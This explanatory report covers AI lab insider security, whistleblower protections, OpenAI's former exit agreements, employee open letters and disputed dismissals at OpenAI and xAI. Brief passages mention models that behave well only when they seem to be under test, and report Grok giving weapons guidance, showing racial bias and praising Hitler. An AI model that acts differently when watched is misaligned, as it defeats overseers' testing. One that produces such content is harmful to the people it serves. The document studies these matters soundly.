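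Eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. This definition could cover a few dozen people or a couple of thousand, depending on how freely the company grants such requests.

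Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision, but it leaves ASL-3 covering mainly employees with no authorised route to the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders too, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. The timing also makes it look as though Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could deliver that month. However, Anthropic stated the limit openly, and two-party authorisation also constrains the excluded employees, though the company does not claim that this protection is enough. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a rewritten version 3.0, built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which are now the place to look for its treatment of insiders.

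OpenAI's tighter security is known mostly through press reports. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had sped up a security overhaul after DeepSeek released its rival model. OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into "tents", and staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the tent before discussing the work in a shared office. It also kept some technology on computers cut off from other networks, put fingerprint scanners on some doors and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. These are sensible precautions against careless talk and file copying, but they apparently did not keep a recorder out of a meeting room fifteen months later.

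### What Washington asks for

After Alfozan's arrest, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers were calling for tighter controls on what AI employees can access. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", according to The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities" for AI companies, but Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* notes that he did not say a state was behind the OpenAI case.

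The formal measures are much milder. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. The government may share threat intelligence, help to vet personnel and stage practice attacks, but a lab can decline this help. An executive order of the same month set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and said that its terms must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

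Intelligence agencies could provide valuable help with vetting. A company can check references and criminal records, but it cannot see that a foreign intelligence officer has been meeting one of its engineers. However, an agency might pass on a vague warning, and the company might then quietly withdraw the engineer's access without telling him what he is suspected of. A fair partnership would need to let him contest the warning.

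### Slower research

Every control takes up someone's time. Machine-learning research depends on people noticing that a colleague's failed experiment explains why their own failed, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to read about it. One person told the Financial Times that OpenAI's tents at first gave staff access to either everything or nothing, though the company later became more selective. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much such rules slow research, so labs that complain about the burden and security teams that dismiss it are both mostly guessing.

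Security controls may hinder safety research more than most other work. A researcher studying why a model behaves well only when it appears to be under test may need to read and alter the model's internal activity, which a copy-resistant interface prevents. If each run also takes two approvals and a day's wait, she will do fewer runs than the team that is making the model more capable through the ordinary interface. A lab can reduce the problem by building secure rooms and tools for this work, if it thinks they are worth the money.

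There is a strong case for accepting some delay to protect model weights, because a lab cannot get a stolen model back. The case is weaker for ordinary research notes, because most will be out of date within a year and the people who could use them best are often colleagues in the same lab.

### Suspicion by nationality

Foreign-born researchers are likely to face more suspicion than their colleagues. Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, and commentators have concluded that foreign staff are a security risk. Amy Kremer, who chairs an advocacy group called Humans First, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Her point that a spy can learn a good deal without stealing a model is fair, but it applies to every employee, regardless of nationality.

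The US Justice Department's China Initiative, launched in November 2018, was an earlier effort to pursue economic espionage, but many of its cases were about academics who had left Chinese ties off their grant forms. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, while only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, in January 2022, a few months after a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, saying it had fed a harmful perception of bias but denying that prejudice had driven the cases.

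The initiative led to some convictions for theft, and China kept trying to acquire American technology after it ended. But it probably harmed security as well as fairness. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, around six in ten had thought about leaving the country. A researcher who goes home because she feels unwelcome can lawfully take everything she knows with her.

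Nationality is also a poor way to find a thief. If a lab had 1,000 employees from countries that worry the government, and one of them stole something this year, that would be a high rate. Yet a lab that suspected all of them would be wrong about 999. It would also miss American citizens such as Ahmad Abouammo, the Twitter manager whom a jury convicted of acting as a Saudi agent.

Security staff are right that foreign governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, sometimes through relatives at home, and that it would be naive to ignore this. But an engineer in that position is first a possible victim and only then a suspect. The lab needs him to report the first approach, and he will do so only if he expects help. If he expects to lose his projects, he has a reason to keep quiet, which makes the pressure more effective. Controls based on a person's access avoid most of this difficulty,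 because everyone who can reach the weights faces the same checks.

### Logs and whistleblowers

A company's logs show that someone copied a file, but rarely why. In the hypothetical case of the forty-page test report, the engineer who sent it to a competitor and the colleague who took it to a lawyer might trigger identical alerts. An investigator who follows up the colleague's alert will find out that the colleague is talking to a lawyer, even without looking for that.

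Monitoring also affects people before they disclose anything. Prosecutors are using questions that Alfozan allegedly asked an internal OpenAI tool against him. An employee who asks a company tool whether a release breaks the law, or how to contact a regulator, leaves the same type of record. Many employees will guess that their questions are recorded and decide not to ask.

Restricting access to a document protects it from thieves, but it also makes it harder for anyone who reports a danger described in it to stay anonymous. When a regulator quotes a document that 160,000 people can open, the company learns almost nothing about the source, but if only five people can open it, all five become suspects, including the four who said nothing.

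Security teams have good reasons to keep precise logs. Without them, a company that has suffered a leak must suspect everybody, and it may settle on the employee who has complained the loudest. Logs can clear that employee. They can also help a genuine whistleblower by proving that he took one report and not the training code beside it. And if investigators stopped whenever a suspect claimed to be a whistleblower, thieves would have a strong reason to make that claim. None of this justifies letting managers search the logs at will.

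A lab could keep its logs and still make it safer to report a danger. It could pay an outside law firm or ombudsman to run a reporting channel that staff can reach from their own phones. The company would receive the substance of each report but no connection records. Inside the company, the lab could apply the two-party rule to investigators. An officer who wanted to read an employee's messages would need approval from someone outside both the security team and that employee's management, and the system would log the search. Automatic alerts could depend on which files and how much data someone moves, and exclude messages to regulators and lawyers.

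Often a whistleblower doesn't need to take the document. The colleague in the example could tell a state official the title and date of the test report, and the official could demand it from the company. Nothing unusual would appear in the logs, and the training method would stay inside the company until an official bound to keep it confidential asked for the report. This works only if the official has the power to demand the report and the company has not destroyed it. It works badly when something is dangerous but breaks no rule, because the official may have no grounds to ask.

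Even a well-designed reporting channel cannot hide the source of a warning that only five people could have given. A lab can forbid managers from trying to identify the employee, and discipline those who do, but in a team that small they may guess anyway. The employee's safety then depends on what the law allows the company to do to someone it suspects of giving the warning.

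## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The news site Vox revealed the practice on 17 May, and OpenAI abandoned it within a week. In June, a group of current and former AI employees asked every leading lab to guarantee them a right to warn the public.

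### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company, which for many employees was worth more than their salary. Equity "vests" in stages as an employee works, and people usually treat vested equity as pay that nobody can take back. Because OpenAI is private, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises.

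The papers employees signed when they joined OpenAI required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or the company would cancel their units. Few of them thought much about this requirement. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, and many employers ask for one. OpenAI's release also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date.

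The software developer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced the key sentences of Vox's report on his blog. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and "even acknowledging that the NDA exists" violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

The secrecy of the exit agreements caused separate harm. If someone left OpenAI and never criticised it, outsiders could not tell whether that person was content or bound by a contract. Current employees also could not learn from former colleagues what they would have to sign, which made it hard for them to object together.

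In two cases that Vox examined, OpenAI also gave people only seven days to sign the papers. It refused to give one employee another week to find a lawyer, and it told a different employee that "we're just doing things by the book". One former employee rejected the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers. He would still have owned the units but might never have been able to sell them. The company could have done this and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

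A court might not have enforced the agreement, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and letting employees keep equity they already owned may not count. OpenAI could have argued that the equity had always been conditional, since employees had accepted the 60-day rule when they joined. No court is known to have ruled on this. Most departing employees signed, understandably, since they had a week to decide and stood to lose millions of dollars.

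### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would develop artificial general intelligence responsibly. He understood from the exit papers and his correspondence with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity if he did not sign the papers within 60 days. Sayidali and colleagues valued the equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value, but he wrote in a forum discussion started by simeon_c that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, refusing to sign would have left the family with about $350,000.

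He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

Because he refused to sign the exit papers, he could still say that he thought the company was behaving recklessly. But the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still barred him from publishing test results or describing training methods. He risked most of his family's wealth to keep the option of criticising OpenAI later, though at the time he wasn't sure what he wanted to say and was a little afraid of media attention.

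One participant in the discussion asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by keeping the equity and giving the money away. Another replied that a non-disparagement agreement with a major lab should disqualify a person from leading AI safety work, and especially from policy jobs. That reply is persuasive in Kokotajlo's case, because a policy expert who has secretly promised never to criticise the largest company in the field can't be relied on for an honest opinion of it.

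### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May, the day after Vox's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in the exit papers since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the entity that held employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI several ways to cancel that equity. Somebody at OpenAI understood the provision well enough to use it against people who asked for more time, though Altman may have signed the papers without reading them.

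On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to stop enforcing existing ones. Kokotajlo therefore apparently did not lose his equity.

The company made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. This is presumably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing only a "majority" of former employees. Mutual promises usually come from individual negotiations, so the exception probably affects few people, though they may well include senior staff who know a great deal.

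OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. OpenAI did not promise to continue the practice, however, and the incorporation papers gave it absolute discretion over who could sell.

Former employees have since criticised the company in terms that the old exit agreements forbade. Fortune (2025) reported that the former researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" in an April 2025 declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his opinion with some caution. But readers can take that into account only if he is free to speak.

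### The four principles

Kokotajlo helped organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which thirteen people signed on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about and wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

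Besides objecting that whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
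2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle twelve days before the letter, but the fourth would require far more of companies. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. Until a company provides such a process, they wanted its employees to remain free to go straight to the public.

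The letter contained no specific accusation, and the newsletter Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers that they would probably be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little. That is plausible, but people with nothing specific to report could give the same explanation. The letter is better evidence that insiders lacked a safe way to report dangers than that they knew of a particular one. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

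### The case for keeping quiet

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the letter. He thought its last principle would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could itself be dangerous. He also warned that the principle would damage trust inside the labs. He said leaders had long let employees talk openly about the risk of catastrophe as long as they kept confidential information to themselves, but that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if those researchers reserved a right to publish it.

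Suppose a researcher writes to her colleagues that a safeguard against biological weapons seems to fail about one time in ten, and asks them to find a mistake in her test. If she expects the message to appear in a newspaper, the lab could end up knowing less about its own risks. She might wait until she is certain or ask a lawyer to soften the wording, and the product team might not send her the next model.

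In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. Saunders uses "trade secrets" for technical knowledge that could help another organisation replicate a system. Confidential information is broader and also includes internal discussions and safety details of no competitive value. Under these definitions, a lab can keep its training method secret and still let an employee reveal that a model failed a test.

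The letter draws a less clear line. Its principle on open criticism makes an exception for trade secrets, but its principle on public disclosure only rules out revealing confidential information unnecessarily. The letter also leaves open who decides whether a company's reporting process is adequate, and an angry employee and a complacent manager would probably disagree. Achiam had a point here, and an independent body with experts able to handle secrets would be a better first recipient than a newspaper. But labs that dislike public disclosure can make it much harder to justify by setting up such a channel.

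Participants in the forum discussion about Kokotajlo also disagreed about ordinary confidentiality agreements. One had signed several with OpenAI (for a month's work, an event and a talk) and saw no problem, because he could still discuss anything he learned elsewhere. Another had met many people who were so unsure what their agreements covered that they said almost nothing about the organisation. A company could reduce this problem by stating in plain language what its staff may discuss.

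None of these arguments supports OpenAI's old exit agreements. The confidentiality agreement that Kokotajlo signed on joining already protected trade secrets and private conversations. The non-disparagement clause mainly added a duty to stay silent about his opinions and about facts that were already public. A company can reasonably pay for that silence in a settlement that the other person is free to refuse, but OpenAI offered departing employees equity that was already theirs.

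### The complaint to the SEC

OpenAI backed down in May on the terms about criticism and equity, but its agreements had other terms. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor-protection laws. On 1 July they wrote to its chairman asking for an investigation, and the letter became public less than two weeks later.

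They relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Using or threatening to use a confidentiality agreement for this purpose breaks the rule. It applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as to those listed on a stock exchange. The complainants objected to four kinds of term:

| Alleged term | Why it might break the rule |
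|---|---|
| A ban on criticism with no exception for reports to the SEC | An employee could read it as forbidding a report |
| The company's consent needed before giving confidential information to federal authorities | The company would learn of a report beforehand and could block it |
| Secrecy about the agreements themselves | An employee could not show the SEC the unlawful terms |
| Giving up any whistleblower award | It removes the money that Congress offered for reporting |

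The consent requirement and the award waiver look like the most serious problems. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR for requiring employees to get permission before discussing certain investigations, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. By that precedent, OpenAI could not avoid a penalty simply by changing its contracts. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* said it was unclear whether the disputed terms were still in force.

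These are allegations, and it was the complainants' own lawyers who described the contracts as "illegal", in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. In that response, it did not directly address the consent requirement or the awards.

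Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and a longtime supporter of whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) said he was concerned that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". In May 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. This does not clear the company, because the SEC often closes investigations without disclosing them.

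Even a successful complaint would have helped only some of the June letter's signers, because the SEC's rule protects reports about possible violations of securities law. An employee who believed that OpenAI had misled investors about a model's safety could use the rule, but an employee who thought the model was dangerous and that investors were well informed about it could not.

### Reporting inside the company

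OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The same month, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to include a way to report breaches. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause existed. OpenAI's old exit agreements had removed almost exactly these two freedoms.

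| | Who receives a report | Can it be anonymous? | Can staff report outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June 2024 letter's proposal | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Yes, verifiably | Yes, including to the public if no adequate process exists |
| OpenAI's policy of 2024 | Managers, legal or personnel staff, or a hotline | Yes, through the hotline | Yes, to government agencies |
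| Anthropic's scaling policy of 2024 | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report concerns that officer | Yes | This channel is internal, but staff may voice safety concerns publicly |

Both labs' systems send reports to the company itself rather than to an independent expert organisation. The letter also calls for a "verifiably" anonymous process, but employees who use a hotline have to trust that nobody will trace the call. Those who know how closely their employer logs its own systems may doubt this.

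Anthropic's reporting channel covers only breaches of the company's own policy, which the company can change. An employee who thought the May 2025 amendment on sophisticated insiders was a mistake could say so, but could not report the missing protection as a breach.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, began campaigning in 2025 for labs to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. Employees need to know who will read a report before they make one, and they may not want to look up the policy on a company computer. Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its rules.

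### A letter the companies supported

"Pacing the Frontier", the largest public statement by AI employees so far, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Signing it did not require employees to oppose their employers. According to the text in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder pointed out that they were asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

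By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI issued a supportive statement, quoted by thezvi, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

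Employees now dare to say somewhat more than they did in 2024, when thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Hundreds have put their names to a warning that AI could develop faster than anyone can control. But they disclosed nothing confidential and accused no company of wrongdoing, and signing a letter is much easier when the chief executive has signed it too. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list, almost a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared their managers, future employers or online abuse.

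### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his post, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards an AI that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken the danger seriously. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build such an AI first because nobody else would behave responsibly.

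Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before their equity starts to vest. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This addresses a common suspicion that lab employees exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to raise the value of their shares. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

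Coxon's sacrifice differed from the one OpenAI demanded of Kokotajlo. Coxon gave up Anthropic equity that he had not yet earned, as people who leave a job early normally do, and there is no report that Anthropic offered to let him keep it in return for silence. His OpenAI equity is a more useful comparison, because under the exit papers that OpenAI used until May 2024, a former employee who had signed would have risked losing such equity by publishing a post like his.

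Coxon, whom Mills calls a whistleblower, warned the public of a danger but revealed no document or hidden incident. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that competition would eventually force it to "cut corners". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. An internal channel for reporting breaches would have been little use to him, because he objected to the company's whole strategy.

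Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger wrote this under his own name while working at Anthropic. Two years earlier, the four people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter while working at OpenAI had all done so anonymously.

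## Staff dismissed after raising concerns

Kokotajlo and Coxon resigned, but OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, and xAI dismissed Devin Kim in September 2025. All three dismissed employees had objected to how their company handled security or safety, and all three dispute the reason it gave for dismissing them. Only Kim is known to have sued, and there is no public report of a ruling on his claim.

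### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the 2023 intrusion

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times report. Jackson (2024) writes in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* that executives told the staff at a meeting that April and informed the board. The public did not find out until the Times reported the breach in July 2024.

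OpenAI did not tell the FBI either. It said that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was a single person with no known ties to a foreign government, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to check these claims, though OpenAI may well have been right.

The intrusion led Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, to send the board a memo. Fortune (2024) reported that he was concerned OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. When he lost his job the following spring, the first news reports gave a reason other than the memo. Woo and Palazzolo, of the technology news site The Information, wrote that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what either man was accused of leaking.

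Aschenbrenner gave his account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said OpenAI's HR department had given him a formal warning after he raised his security concerns with the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In the alleged leak, he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that advanced AI would require, and asked for comments. OpenAI said the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. He also said the company had questioned him about his team's "loyalty to the company". NDTV quotes him as saying that OpenAI made clear when it fired him that "the security memo was a major reason". Fortune reported that OpenAI told the Times the memo was not the cause.

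Both accounts could be partly true. Aschenbrenner admits sending the document, and someone who only wants useful comments can still give away confidential information. But a company that is annoyed with an employee may punish a breach that it would overlook in somebody else. OpenAI's account would be much more plausible if Izmailov had shared something similar and had never written to the board, but nobody has said publicly what he is supposed to have shared.

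Office politics may also have played a part. Woo and Palazzolo describe Aschenbrenner as an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Questions about a team's loyalty are more relevant to that dispute than to an inquiry into one document. It is usually lawful, though unattractive, to dismiss a defeated rival's ally.

Even if Aschenbrenner was dismissed solely because of the memo, he might have had no legal claim. Weak security against foreign spies is dangerous, but it probably broke no law in 2023, so the memo was probably not a protected disclosure. He recovered better than most dismissed employees can expect to. Two months after his dismissal he published an essay on the future of AI that went viral, and he later turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025).

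### Ryan Beiermeister and "adult mode"

The American Bazaar reports that in October 2025 Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, opposed the plan. The company fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, and told her the reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the allegation was "absolutely false". The Currency carries the opening of the Journal's report.

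Later coverage encouraged readers to connect her dismissal with her objection. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* carried the comment "This is shady." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* put the company's reason in the headline and her criticism of adult mode just below it. The order of events is weak evidence that she was fired for objecting. An executive in charge of product policy presumably objects to products often, so her dismissal would have followed some objection whatever the reason for it.

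It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and what OpenAI has done about similar complaints. Retaliation is much less likely if he complained before Beiermeister criticised adult mode. OpenAI has a good reason to keep such details private, because the colleague is entitled to some confidentiality, but a company that had invented a pretext would keep them private too. An employer that receives a discrimination complaint has to deal with it, even if the accused is an internal critic.

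Beiermeister would face much the same legal difficulty as Aschenbrenner. Erotic conversation between a chatbot and a verified adult is generally legal, so opposing it is a policy disagreement. A whistleblower law would probably protect her only if she had warned of something unlawful, such as a failure to keep children out.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built tools that its researchers used to collect training data and inspect models. Most of what is publicly known about his dismissal comes from *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX*, a complaint that presents only his side. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed it in a California state court on 9 June 2026.

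Kim says he began complaining in December 2024 that xAI gave safety too little money and attention. In January 2025 he warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed using stronger tests and training the model to refuse questions about such weapons. He also studied Grok's political and racial biases with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. He concluded that the model discriminated against certain racial groups, and in August he sent a report to the legal department.

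Kim's supervisor was Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI. Kim alleges that Ba told him "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, "AI will kill us all anyway". According to Kim, Ba ignored Elon Musk's expectation that the company would test its models properly.

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim briefed Musk on the bias project. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings around the following week, but on Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room and said that the project was "not working out". Kim telephoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left the room. Kim says Ba made several accusations during the meeting and then withdrew them. He also says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had kept changing his reason for firing him.

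xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Ba left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto, Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports. There is no public report of a reply from him, or of xAI's answer in court.

Changing explanations for a dismissal are some of the best evidence an employee can have, because an employer with a real reason can usually stick to it. But much of this evidence depends on Hendrycks, who is not a neutral witness because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that announced Kim as its president the week before the lawsuit. xAI could also point out that Ba had tolerated Kim's complaints for nine months. Kim's lawyers could answer that Kim had just bypassed Ba to take his findings to Musk,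 and was about to present them to the rest of the leadership.

Kim's complaint also suggests other motives for his dismissal. Kim says Musk told him on 12 September that Ba could not name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. If Ba learned of that conversation, he may have acted out of wounded pride. In a separate claim, Kim's lawyers argue that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. Lawyers often plead several theories, but each additional motive makes it easier for xAI to argue that safety had little to do with the dismissal.

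California's general whistleblower statute can protect Kim's internal complaints, but only if he had reasonable cause to think he was reporting a violation of the law. His lawyers cite a federal law on distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. That law applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends violence, and a chatbot's maker rarely knows that.

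The consumer-protection argument looks stronger, because xAI may have misled customers if it told them that Grok was safe and unbiased when its own research showed otherwise. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required by European Union rules. That is perhaps the clearest breach in the complaint, but Kim doesn't claim to have reported it, so it is evidence of Ba's attitude rather than of a protected disclosure.

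His lawyers write that events proved him right. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI blamed on "deprecated code" and manipulation by users. Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a political bias. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that months after he left, people used Grok to digitally undress others in pictures, which caused a global uproar. These episodes make his worries look reasonable but do not show why Ba fired him.

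### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, whom headlines have also called an OpenAI whistleblower, resigned in August 2024 and was not dismissed. He had come to believe that ChatGPT misused copyrighted data, and he took his objections to the New York Times that October. "If you believe what I believe, you have to just leave the company," he told the paper, according to KQED.

Police found Balaji, who was 26, dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November 2024. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide and confirmed this in a February 2025 report, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter quoted by SFist (2025), the medical examiner's office said it had found no evidence for any other conclusion, and the police said they had found insufficient evidence of a homicide. His parents dispute the ruling. They hired their own investigator and sued to obtain the full police report, and his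 mother still objected after the medical examiner's report came out, Futurism reported. The official findings do not connect his death with his former employer.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An at-will employer need not give a reason for a dismissal, and can give one as vague as "not working out". An employee who suspects retaliation must therefore prove the manager's motive, which managers seldom write down. SpaceX was unusually frank in 2022, when it dismissed several engineers for "conceiving, writing, and distributing" an open letter that criticised Musk's online sexual remarks. Both sides therefore agree that the letter led to those dismissals, and can argue about whether the law protected it.

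Many dismissals have more than one cause. Most employees have missed a deadline, quarrelled with a colleague or sent a file to the wrong place. Someone who keeps warning about a model may also be tiring to work with for unrelated reasons. Even the manager who dismisses them may not know what decided it.

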